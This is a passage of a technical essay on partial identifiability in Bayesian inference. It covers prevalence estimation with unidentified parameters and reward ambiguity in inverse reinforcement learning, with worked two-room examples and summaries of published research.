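| Model and prior on test accuracy | Error, population 1 | Intervals containing the truth, population 1 | Error, population 2 | Intervals containing the truth, population 2 |
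|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified, each accuracy about 82% | 1.9 points | 100% | 7.6 points | 4% |
| Unidentified, each accuracy about 91% | 3.7 points | 100% | 5.4 points | 91% |
| Identifiable, uniform prior | 6.4 points | 93% | 13.3 points | 23% |
| Identifiable, each accuracy about 82% | 2.1 points | 98% | 7.2 points | 6% |

The unidentified model with either crude prior had a smaller error than the identifiable one with a uniform prior. The groups were so similar that even 2,000 people provided too little information for identifiability to help much. Gustafson concludes that having a reasonable prior was what mattered in this comparison. This is good evidence against San Martín and González's view that Bayesian analysis offers only "illusory solutions" when the parameters of interest are unidentified.

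In the second population, one test cleared only 65% of healthy people, far below the 82% expected under the first prior. With that prior, the unidentified model's estimates of prevalence were about seven percentage points too high, and its 80% intervals almost always missed the true value. The identifiable model did almost as badly with the same prior. A large enough sample would eventually have corrected its error, but would not have corrected the unidentified model's.

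### Intervals that always miss

Gustafson (2011) points out in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* that, with unlimited data, an interval from an unidentified model settles on a fixed range, which either contains the truth or doesn't. If the agency knows that φ is 40%, its central 80% interval for strain A runs from 4% to 36%. Every sufficiently large survey will then produce an interval that contains the truth if it is 20% and misses it if it is 38%.

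The 80% figure is still correct in the sense that, if we drew many true values from the agency's prior, 80% of them would fall inside their intervals. But the figure applies to an imaginary series of populations, and it holds only if the prior matches how often each kind of population occurs.

The data also don't show whether the interval misses. Gustafson proves that the prior probability of a miss is the same for every value of φ. In the strain example, the interval misses when strain A causes less than 10% or more than 90% of infections, and the survey contains no information about strain A's share. An agency that gets the infection rate it expected therefore has no more reason to trust its interval than one that gets a surprising rate.

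In a more complicated model, misses can be hard to recognise even for someone who knows the truth. Gustafson considers a randomised trial in which some people take the treatment whatever the researchers tell them, and others never take it. The trial can't show how the first group would have fared without treatment or the second group with it. Under uniform priors, the 95% interval for the average treatment effect missed the true value only when these two unknowns took extreme values in opposite directions. But in many of these misses, the average effect itself was near the middle of its prior.

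Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, asked whether the shape of the posterior is useful beyond the identified set. In the trial example, the full posterior typically put about 18% more probability density on the true effect than a simpler method that cut the prior down to the identified set. However, he drew the true values from the same prior he used for the inference, so the result shows that the shape is useful to someone whose prior is right.

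Moon and Schorfheide (2012) are more cautious in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*. They show that in large samples a Bayesian interval leaves out part of the estimated identified set, while a classical confidence set extends beyond it. The agency's 80% interval leaves out everything between 36% and 40%, although the survey is as compatible with 38% as with 20%. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the identified set and information about *p*(λ | φ) alongside the interval. The agency would say that strain A infects between 0 and 40% of people, and that the narrower range comes from assuming that every split between the strains is equally likely. Other economists replace the single prior with a set of priors, an approach that *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) develops.

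### Do priors fabricate information?

Schmidt, Emelko and Thompson (2020) make a harsher criticism in *Recognizing Structural Nonidentifiability*, that when the data contain no information about a parameter, the subjective prior "effectively fabricates information" about it. They study models of microbial risk, including how the chance of illness depends on the dose of norovirus or a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. They warn that a model with such a parameter can fit the data well and still give badly wrong predictions, and they want researchers to check identifiability before running an experiment.

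This is a fair description of the agency's estimate of 20%. Nobody had any evidence about how the infections divided between the strains, and treating every split as equally likely did not supply any. But it isn't true of every prior. Suppose a laboratory sequences samples from 50 randomly chosen infected people and finds strain A in 35 of them. Starting from the uniform prior, the estimate of strain A's share of infections becomes about 69%, give or take 6 points. Combining this with the survey gives an estimate that strain A infects about 28% of the population, give or take 2.5 points.

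As with the study of how long infections last, the agency can enter the laboratory result as a prior or as data. If *z* is that result, the posterior is

$$p(\varphi, \lambda \mid \text{data}, z) \;\propto\; p(\text{data} \mid \varphi)\, p(\varphi)\, \big[\, p(z \mid \varphi, \lambda)\, p(\lambda \mid \varphi) \,\big].$$

We can read the bracket as an informative prior on λ or as a second likelihood multiplied by the old prior. A prior built from separate measurements is therefore more data, and calling it a prior doesn't make it subjective. The survey and the sequencing together identify λ, since sequencing more samples would narrow its posterior towards a single value. Johnson and Hanson take this view in their comment on Gustafson. They would no longer go out of their way to make a model identifiable, but would work hard to find independent information for the prior.

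An official who had never seen a sequencing result could write down exactly the same prior on a hunch. The posterior would be just as narrow, and nothing in it would show whether the prior came from sequencing or a hunch. The difference is whether there is outside evidence about λ, meaning an observation that would probably have come out differently if λ had been different. The sequencing results are such evidence. A second survey with the original test is not, however large it is, because it only measures φ again. For the two-room agent, λ includes whether the reward belongs to the room or to the buttons, so the evidence has to come from something other than more button presses in the same building.

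## Which reward functions produce the same behaviour?

For a soft-optimal agent, an observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy. Even more reward functions fit the behaviour of an exactly optimal agent.

### Flawless behaviour

Every constant reward, including Ng and Russell's zero reward, is consistent with any behaviour. An observer can exclude these rewards by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If the agent never presses X in room A, pressing X there must then be suboptimal. Skalse and Abate prove that without this assumption, the agent's behaviour does not even determine which policies are optimal.

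With the assumption, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise every reward that fits. We can rearrange their condition as

$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] - k(s,a).$$

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is now the discount factor. 𝔼 is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probability. The value *v*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it acts optimally, and *k*(*s*, *a*) is how much of this it loses by taking action *a* once and acting optimally afterwards. The loss is zero for the best actions and positive for all others.

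The observer can choose any *v*, and any positive *k* for the actions the agent never takes. In the two-room building, the reward is four numbers, one for each button in each room. The observer also has four free choices, two values (*v*) and two losses (*k*). So even if the agent always presses the best button, a lifetime of observations gives no equation that the reward must satisfy and shows only that both losses are positive.

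For example, the reward could give the same positive amount for each observed action and nothing for the others. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* allows any positive amount in each state, but that can fail. If pressing Y in A gave 1,000 and pressing X in B gave 1, the agent would do better to move back and forth between the rooms. Ng and Russell got a single answer by choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from its alternatives. That is a sensible way to choose, but the agent's actual reward may be different.

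An observer who sees only the agent's path learns even less. An optimal agent that starts in room B stays there, so the observer never sees what it would do in room A. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in unvisited states can vary almost freely, as long as going there does not become attractive.

### One free number per state

A soft-optimal agent reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much the mistake costs. Let *v*(*s*) now be the total reward plus entropy that the agent expects from state *s* onwards, and let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that it takes action *a* there. If entropy has a weight of 1, also called a temperature of 1, then

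$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')], \qquad v(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-v(s)}.$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* first. If we take the logarithm of the last equation and substitute the first, we get

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

This has the same form as the formula for exact optimality, but the behaviour now determines *k*, which is −log π(*a* | *s*). The behaviour still does not determine *v*. If we choose any *v* and use the formula to define *r*, then *Q*(*s*, *a*) equals log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*). Exponentiating this and summing over the actions gives *e* to the power *v*(*s*), because the probabilities add up to 1, so the chosen *v* satisfies the middle equation. Kang shows that these equations have only one solution for a given reward, so *v* is the value function for this reward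 and π is its soft-optimal policy.

Cao and colleagues prove this for soft-optimal agents. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the equivalent result for the economists' model, in which random shocks to the payoffs make choices vary.

Counting gives the same result. With 100 states and five actions, a reward function consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, since the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one per state. Of these, 99 can affect choices in other environments. The remaining one can't, because adding the same constant to every *v* only adds a constant to every reward.

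### Two rewards for the same agent

Suppose the two-room agent presses Y in room A and X in room B, each with probability 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the observer sets *v* to 0 in both rooms, each press that leads to B gets a reward of ln 0.8, or −0.22, and each other press gets ln 0.2, or −1.61. This function rewards pressing a particular button in each room, and that button is worth ln 4, or 1.39, more than the other.

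Now let *D* stand for *v*(B) − *v*(A). If the reward depends only on the room, both buttons in room A must have the same reward. This requires

$$\log 0.8 - 0.9\,v(B) = \log 0.2 - 0.9\,v(A), \quad\text{so}\quad D = \frac{\ln 4}{0.9} \approx 1.54.$$

Room B gives the same condition. Every step that starts in B is then worth 1.54 more than a step that starts in A, whichever button the agent presses.

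Both rewards fit the behaviour perfectly. An agent rewarded for the buttons gets 1.39 immediately for a good press, while an agent rewarded for room B gets nothing for the press but 1.54 one step later, which is worth 1.39 after discounting.

Then the electrician swaps the wires, so that X switches rooms and Y stays. In room A, the agent must now press X to reach B. The immediate reward for doing this, compared with pressing Y, is

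$$r(A,X) - r(A,Y) = 0.9D - \ln 4.$$

In room B, the agent must press Y to stay, and the comparison between Y and X gives the same number. We also need the difference in future value. Let *v*′ be the values in the rewired building. In either room, heading for B rather than A adds 0.9 × (*v*′(B) − *v*′(A)) to the comparison, so the agent heads for B with the same probability *p* from both rooms. The value of a room equals the *Q* of any action there minus the logarithm of that action's probability. Apply this to the button that leads to B in each room. The future values and the log *p* terms cancel, which leaves

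$$v'(B) - v'(A) = r(B,Y) - r(A,X) = D.$$

The log-odds of heading for B are therefore

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.9D - \ln 4 + 0.9D = 1.8D - \ln 4.$$

The agent heads for B 20% of the time with *D* = 0, 50% with *D* = 0.77 and 80% with *D* = 1.54. The observer can get any other probability strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing a suitable *D*.

### How methods choose the free numbers

Any method that reports a single reward has to choose *v*. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly treat *v* as constant, as if the agent ignored the future. In the two-room building, a constant *v* gives the reward for buttons.

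Other methods assume that the reward depends only on the state. Kang examines one of them, adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's. The method tries to learn the reward and *v* as separate parts of the classifier. This can work, but Kang's argument requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, states that are well enough connected, and training that reaches its exact optimum. In the two-room building, an observer could recover a state-only reward up to a constant, but the forecast of 80% would depend on the assumption that the agent cares only about rooms.

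Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state instead. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, this action is replacing the engine, whose cost the modeller specifies in advance. Kang describes the device as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not limit the behaviour that the model can fit. But it does affect forecasts. In the two-room building, an observer might set the reward for X to zero in both rooms, or do the same for Y. The table shows what follows from each convention. (In the first two rows, a constant added to all four rewards makes the numbers simpler.)

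| Convention | *D* | Y in A | X in A | X in B | Y in B | Heads for B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* is constant | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 20% |
| Only the room matters | 1.54 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 80% |
| X is worth 0 | −13.86 | 13.86 | 0 | 0 | −13.86 | almost never |
| Y is worth 0 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 48% |

If X is worth nothing, the agent gets 13.86 for entering B in the original building and loses 13.86 for leaving. A round trip from B still loses 1.39 after discounting, so the agent makes the same mistakes at the same rate. But after the swap, it can collect 13.86 at every step by standing in room A and pressing Y. The agent's original behaviour gives us no reason to think this reward function is less likely than the other three.

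Fixing an action's reward is reasonable when somebody knows what it is, as a bus company knows the price of an engine, but much riskier as a default. The observer could also put a prior on *v*, or watch the same agent in a second, sufficiently different environment.

### Shaping, redistribution and rescaling

Skalse and Abate describe the same ambiguity as a set of changes to a reward function that leave the policy alone. One of them is *potential shaping*, which adds

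$$v(s) - \gamma\,v(s')$$

to the reward for each transition, for any choice of *v*. The agent pays 0.9*v*(*s*′) on entering a state and gets *v*(*s*′) back one step later, when it is worth exactly what the agent paid. Over a whole path, everything cancels except the value of the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[v(s_t)-\gamma v(s_{t+1})\big] = v(s_0).$$

The agent cannot change where it started, so shaping adds the same amount to the total for every policy.

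Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. The proof applies to true shaping, which depends on where the agent actually ends up. For example, a reward of 1.39 for ending a step in B and a reward of 1.54 for starting a step there differ only by true shaping, and both predict 80% after the swap. Changing *v* reversed the forecast in the two-room example because the reward there depends only on the state and the action, so the formula for *r* has to attach the shaping reward to a button, based on where that button used to lead. Pressing Y in room A still incurs the penalty for entering B after the electrician has made Y stay in A.

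This difference is an example of *redistribution over next states*. If a reward can depend on the next state, the agent's behaviour depends only on the average reward for each action, so the observer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing that average. A transition that never happens can have any reward, so a reward for ending in B and a reward for pressing the buttons that lead there can fit the same presses. The two rewards differ only for transitions that are impossible in the original building, such as pressing Y in A and staying in A.

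Redistribution also applies when both outcomes occur. Suppose button Y jams 10% of the time, and the observer has worked out that the average reward for pressing it is 1. The reward might be 1 either way, or it might be 21 when the button works and −179 when it jams, since 0.9 × 21 − 0.1 × 179 = 1. If the jam rate rises to 11%, the average stays at 1 in the first case but falls to −1 in the second.

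*Rescaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An observer can work out the scale only for a noisy agent whose temperature they know. Getting the temperature wrong is fairly harmless, because the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly in the original environment. Skalse and Abate prove that any other error in the soft-optimal model, such as assuming the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, can make this ranking wrong.

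They also analyse *Boltzmann-rational* agents, which judge each action as if they would behave perfectly afterwards, then choose between the actions with some randomness. The behaviour of these agents leaves the same ambiguity about the reward function as that of soft-optimal agents.

| Behavioural model | What the policy leaves open | Determines the best policies in the same environment? | Determines the ranking of all policies there? |
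|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal, may ignore equally good actions | Constant rewards, among many others | No | No |
| Exactly optimal, uses every best action | Shaping, redistribution and the cost of each unused action | Yes | Not in general |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational, known temperature | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational, unknown temperature | Shaping, redistribution and rescaling | Yes | Yes |

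The ambiguity in the last two rows is harmless as long as nobody changes the building or the discount factor, because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total, redistribution leaves every average unchanged, and rescaling preserves the order of the policies.

### How small a change is enough?

Cao and colleagues connect the interest in new environments to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes. Skalse and colleagues show how little the old behaviour may reveal about the new decisions. For any action in any state where the transition probabilities have changed, and for any number, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and makes that action worth exactly that number, on average, in the new environment. The proof is the same calculation as for the jammed button, with one equation for the old average, one for the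 new, and at least two rewards to adjust.

Skalse and Abate's theorem about slight changes in the transition probabilities extends this to whole reward functions. The theorem holds whichever policy the observer sees. They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, provided that in at least one state the agent's action affects where it goes next.

Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around. The floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give the opposite values for moves to the left, they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent moves exactly as it intends,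 the first makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

Skalse and colleagues point out that their result relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. But excluding such rewards does not remove the problem in the two-room building. Suppose a fault makes each press do the opposite of what it used to do with probability ε, so that ε = 1 is the full swap. The same steps as before give the log-odds that the agent presses its usual button:

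$$\ln 4 - 1.8\,\varepsilon D.$$

However small ε is, a large enough *D* reverses the agent's behaviour. A change in the discount factor from 0.9 to γ′, with the original wiring, has a similar effect. The log-odds become

$$\ln 4 + (\gamma' - 0.9)\,D.$$

These formulas also show how strange the reward must be. With a 1% fault, the agent would press its usual button 80% of the time under the reward for buttons and 79.6% under the reward for being in room B, a difference nobody would notice. *D* would have to be about 154 to bring the probability down to 20%. Compared with pressing X in A, the agent would then lose about 137 by pressing Y in A and gain 154 by pressing Y in B. For a reduction in the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 to have the same effect, *D* would have to be about 277.

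The theorems are less worrying for small changes than for large ones, as long as the observer can rule out enormous rewards that almost cancel. The full swap, which is a large change, reversed the forecast with two rewards that most people would find ordinary. The presses provide no information about *D* in either case, so an observer who dismisses 154 as absurd is already relying on a prior on *v*.

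## What happens when a prior is put on the reward?

A prior on the reward function lets the observer forecast the agent's behaviour in any new environment, but the behaviour observed so far can revise only part of that prior. In the two-room example, the values *v* determine what the agent does after the electrician's visit. Once the observer knows the policy, the distribution of *v* is still the prior distribution conditional on that policy.

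### How Bayesian IRL works

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using an agent's actions to update a probability distribution over reward functions. They argued that an IRL problem usually contains too little information to determine a single reward function. In their four-state example, the agent keeps returning to a state from which it sometimes drifts to two others, and a high reward in any of these three states would explain its behaviour.

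The method starts with a prior on the reward in every state. It then needs the likelihood of each observed action. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational:

$$p(a \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

Here *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward for taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. If α is 0, the agent chooses actions at random, and as α grows, it makes fewer mistakes. The agent's policy does not change over time, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of these probabilities.

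The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with PolicyWalk, a random walk like the one Semochkina and Walsh used for the SIS model. Unlike their walk, PolicyWalk also keeps track of the best policy for the current reward function. At each step it proposes slightly raising or lowering the reward in one state and checks whether the old policy is still the best. If not, it updates the policy, which usually takes little computation because the reward has changed only slightly.

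Ramachandran and Amir prove that this walk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion as the number of states grows. Rescaling the rewards to meet this condition changes how likely a noisy agent is to make mistakes, though they say the condition is no real restriction because the optimal policy stays the same. With rewards this small and about one observation per state, the data can change the relative probability of two reward functions only by a limited factor, so the guarantee covers posteriors that stay fairly close to the prior.

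Later work has mostly tried to speed up the computation. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that working out a policy for every proposed reward is impractical when each policy takes hours to train. They instead train one neural network to approximate the posterior and another to imitate the agent, and keep the two consistent. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the random walk but makes each step much simpler, and scales better than PolicyWalk. Neither method makes the data more informative about the reward.

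### Choosing one reward from the posterior

Ramachandran and Amir recommend reporting the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error. The mean is also useful for acting on the agent's behalf. The best policy for the mean reward has the smallest average loss over the posterior, because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the most probable reward to the posterior mean. They object that the mean averages over many rewards that don't fit the behaviour, so the mean may not fit it either. In their example, an agent moves along a chain of five states. One action usually takes it to the right, and the other sends it back to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the agent should always head right. Choi and Kim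 gave the two end rewards normal priors centred on the true values and restricted them to between 0 and 1. The best policy for the posterior mean was wrong in the leftmost state, while the best policy for the most probable reward was correct in every state.

This comparison was a little unfair to the mean. Cutting the priors off at 0 and 1 moves their averages to about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right, so the mean started far from the truth, while the most probable reward would have been exactly right without any data. However, the most probable reward also gave the correct policy under a uniform prior, which has no peak, while the mean's policy was wrong in two states.

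The choice between the two matters less when the posterior is symmetrical, but neither can resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate prove that their test for acceptable ambiguity has the same result whichever rule a method uses to pick one reward from the identified set. Any such rule returns the same reward for an agent whose reward depends on rooms and one whose reward depends on buttons, so the forecast for the rewired building must be wrong for at least one of them.

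### Knowledge and convenience

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. A uniform prior between two limits suits an observer who knows nothing about the reward. Normal and Laplacian priors, which are concentrated around zero, suit problems in which most states have rewards near zero. A prior with peaks at both extremes suits planning problems, in which a few goal states are valuable and the rest aren't. All four priors treat the reward in each state as independent of the rewards in other states, which is a default when there is no other information.

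Ramachandran and Amir also tested a prior that encoded more knowledge. They used an adventure game in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon, and two situations that differ in only one detail often have similar rewards. For instance, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. A prior that linked such neighbouring situations gave clearly smaller errors than the uniform and normal priors. They nonetheless left open whether background knowledge could supply more informative priors for particular problems.

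Researchers often choose priors for convenience. Chan and van der Schaar, who apply their method to medical records, use a prior with mean zero and variance one "for simplicity", though they note that other priors could be used. Ramachandran and Amir let rewards depend only on the state, partly to avoid overfitting, which rules out rewards for pressing particular buttons from the start. Choi and Kim show that several methods that don't mention priors are equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a uniform or normal prior, with a suitable measure of fit.

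Choi and Kim's experiments show how much the choice of prior can matter. They divided a grid of 576 squares into regions, gave each region a random reward, and tried to infer these rewards from 500 observed moves. The table compares their method under a uniform prior and under the normal prior they had drawn the rewards from.

| Regions | Error in the rewards, uniform prior | Error in the rewards, true prior | Value lost by the resulting policy, uniform prior | Value lost by the resulting policy, true prior |
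|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |

The true prior reduced the error in the rewards by more than 80% in every row, but its effect on the policy was much less consistent. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the behaviour. If the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.1, someone who ignored the behaviour and guessed zero for every region would have had errors of about 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, which is no worse. (The paper gives 0.1 as the variance, but the errors fit a standard deviation of 0.1 much better.)

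### A normal prior in the two-room building

Suppose an observer has watched the two-room agent long enough to know its policy exactly. The agent heads for room B 80% of the time from either room, and the discount factor is 0.9. Before watching, the observer gave each of the four rewards an independent normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

As in the example of the two strains, the posterior has one factor that the data update and one that they don't:

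$$p(r \mid \text{data}) = p(\pi \mid \text{data})\; p(v \mid \pi).$$

(We can swap *r* for the pair π and *v* because each determines the other.) The policy π is now certain, so only the second factor matters. For any *v*, the formula for soft-optimal agents gives the four rewards, and the prior says how probable they are. If *D* is again *v*(B) − *v*(A), this works out as

$$p(D \mid \pi) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{D^2 + (\ln 4 - 0.9D)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

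*D* is how much more the average button pays in room B than in room A. The expression ln 4 − 0.9*D* is how much more the agent's usual button pays than the other button in the same room. The prior favours small rewards, so it splits the explanation between rooms and buttons. The posterior for *D* is normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{0.9\ln 4}{1.81} \approx 0.69, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1.81}} \approx 0.74\,\sigma.$$

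After the swap, the log-odds of heading for B are 1.8*D* − ln 4. With *D* at 0.69, the agent heads for B 46% of the time. If it cared only about rooms, the figure would be 80%, and if it cared only about buttons, 20%. The estimate of 46% falls between these because of the shape of the prior.

The 95% interval for this probability runs from 6% to 92% if σ is 1, and from 40% to 53% if σ is 0.1. The behaviour is the same in both cases and the observer knows it perfectly, so the extra precision comes entirely from σ.

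A uniform prior doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to choose its limits. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, the interval runs from 16% to 82%. If each lies between −10 and 10, it runs from almost 0% to almost 100%. With a Laplacian prior, the most probable reward function assigns 0.73 to pressing X in room B, −0.73 to pressing X in room A, and 0 to pressing Y. It predicts 48%, although few people would propose it as an account of what the agent wants.

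The behaviour provides some evidence about σ. Any reward function that produces this policy has at least one reward of magnitude 0.69 or more, which is about seven standard deviations from zero if σ is 0.1. The observed policy is more than 10²⁰ times as probable if σ is 1 as it is if σ is 0.1. An observer who estimated σ from the behaviour would get about 0.73, and an interval from 11% to 85%.

However, this check works only because the same σ applies to both the part of the reward that affects the policy and the part that doesn't. An observer could instead put a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 directly on *v*(A) and *v*(B), independently of the policy. The forecast would then be 20%, with an interval from 13% to 29%, and no behaviour in the original building could be evidence against that prior.

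### Ruling rewards out

An observer can also give some reward functions a probability of zero. In the two-room building, if the observer allows only rewards that depend on the room, the behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant. *D* must then be 1.54, and the forecast is 80% with no uncertainty.

Cao and colleagues work out when this succeeds in general. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. When each action has only one possible outcome, a chain of these links must connect all the states. The two-room building meets this condition because the agent can reach both rooms from room A. The condition would fail if the agent had to alternate between a set of day rooms and a set of night rooms. Adding 1 to the reward in every night room and subtracting 0.9 in every day room would not change the agent's behaviour, because it can't avoid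 either set.

The agent's behaviour can show that this kind of restriction is wrong. If the reward depends only on the room, the agent must head for B with the same probability from both rooms. If it did so 80% of the time from A but only 60% from B, no such reward would fit. Cao and colleagues suggest that the observer could then choose the values that make the reward depend as little as possible on the action.

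But passing the test doesn't confirm the restriction. The agent in our example passes, and so does one that gets the same bonus for its usual button in each room.

A preference for sparse rewards, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, doesn't identify the reward function either. No reward function with only one non-zero number fits the 80% policy, but several with two do. One for rooms predicts 80% after the swap, and one for buttons predicts 20%. The strange one that makes X worth nothing also has two non-zero numbers, and it predicts that the agent will almost never head for B.

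Skalse and Abate analyse restrictions on the reward in general, and warn that a restriction helps only if the true reward is in the allowed set. The observer must also refuse to return a reward from outside that set, because in their theorems about new environments, every true reward, however ordinary, has a misleading rival that fits the old behaviour. Allowing only rewards for a single transition, for example, removes potential shaping, because no two of these rewards differ by it. Excluding rewards that depend on the next state removes pure redistribution, but not the combination of redistribution and shaping that separates the reward for rooms from the reward for buttons.

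### Restrictions that were true by design

Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, show that restricting the reward to known features leaves only the members of the identified set that those features can express. There may be one such reward function, or none. In one of their grids, a wall forces the agent to walk up the left-hand side before it can go anywhere else, so the rewards along that side could change without affecting its policy. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. This reduced the unknowns from 100 numbers to two weights, and made the reward identifiable, either exactly or up to a constant, in all four layouts they tried. If the agent also cared about a third landmark, the observer would get either no answer or the wrong weights.

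In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) ran a more ambitious test by letting the agent's reward change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse because *v* is then free at every step. They first looked for the reward function that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the final step and works backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. When none can, it records a change and starts again from there. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes.

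The algorithm was tested on a grid of 25 squares, with 50 steps per run and a reward that changed five times. Given either the exact policy or eight million runs, it recovered the times of all five changes. From one million runs it found only 3.5 changes on average, and from 200,000 only 1.1. With less data, a simpler but false history of the reward still fit the behaviour, and the algorithm is designed to prefer simple histories.

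In their other experiment, the agent valued a home square and a water square, and how much it valued each changed over time. The observer assumed only that a few features could describe the reward at every step, and didn't know which features those were. Finding the smallest number of features is computationally hard, so they used a standard approximation. They then predicted the agent's behaviour from the inferred reward in two new grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. The table shows the log-likelihood of the agent's actual behaviour under each prediction, where higher is better.

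| Prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| From the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| From the inferred reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Agent keeps its old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| From a reward that never changes, given the true features | −1.324 | −1.328 |

In the first grid, restricting the reward to few features closed 94% of the gap between assuming no change in behaviour and knowing the true reward. In the second, it closed 73%. This is good evidence that a structural assumption can make forecasts for new environments accurate. But the restriction was correct here, because the true reward had only two features. The last method in the table falsely assumed that the reward never changed, and it did worse than assuming that the agent would carry on as before. A restriction can therefore make a forecast better or worse than having no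 theory of the agent's goals, depending on whether the restriction is true.

### Between a soft prior and a hard restriction

A soft prior gives more weight to some rewards in the identified set than to others, while a hard restriction removes rewards from the set. We can move gradually from one to the other in the two-room building. Give each reward a standard deviation of 1, but let the rewards for the two buttons in a room have a correlation of *c*. The posterior for *D* becomes

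$$p(D \mid \pi) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{D^2}{1+c} + \frac{(\ln 4 - 0.9D)^2}{1-c}\right]\right).$$

As *c* approaches 1, the second term makes any difference between the buttons in a room very improbable, and the prior becomes the restriction to rooms. An observer could equally well correlate the two presses that lead to B with each other, and the two that lead to A with each other. This exchanges 1 + *c* and 1 − *c* in the formula, and the prior becomes a restriction to buttons. The table shows the forecast for heading to B after the swap, with 95% intervals.

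| Correlation | Buttons in the same room correlated | Presses leading to the same room correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% (6–92%) | 46% (6–92%) |
| 0.5 | 64% (15–95%) | 31% (5–80%) |
| 0.9 | 77% (50–92%) | 22% (9–46%) |
| 0.99 | 80% (73–85%) | 20% (15–26%) |
| 1 | 80% (no uncertainty) | 20% (no uncertainty) |

The behaviour favours strong correlations over weak ones. If the four rewards were unrelated, the agent would be somewhat unlikely to head for B equally often from both rooms, so a correlation of 0.99 makes the observed policy about ten times as probable as a correlation of zero does. But this is true of both columns, and the behaviour supports them equally to within 1%. Two observers could each find that the data favoured their prior and end up with narrow intervals that don't overlap.

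With a correlation of 0.99, each observer still gives the other's explanation a tiny probability, so watching the agent in the rewired building could eventually change their minds. But an observer who has ruled out the true reward by using a correlation of 1 can only discover that no reward in the allowed set fits the agent's behaviour.

Skalse and Abate show how to use a restriction without being certain of it. If the true reward has a 95% chance of being in the allowed set, and the restriction removes the ambiguity within that set, an observer who returns a reward from the set will be right at least 95% of the time. In the two-room building, someone who is 90% sure that the agent cares only about rooms, and gives the other 10% to it caring only about buttons, should weight the two forecasts by those probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%.

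## What would a prior sensitivity analysis of an inferred reward show?

A prior sensitivity analysis shows which forecasts about an agent would stay the same if the prior changed. This can show the observer which conclusions the behaviour supports by itself, but it does not identify the reward function, because it adds no observations.

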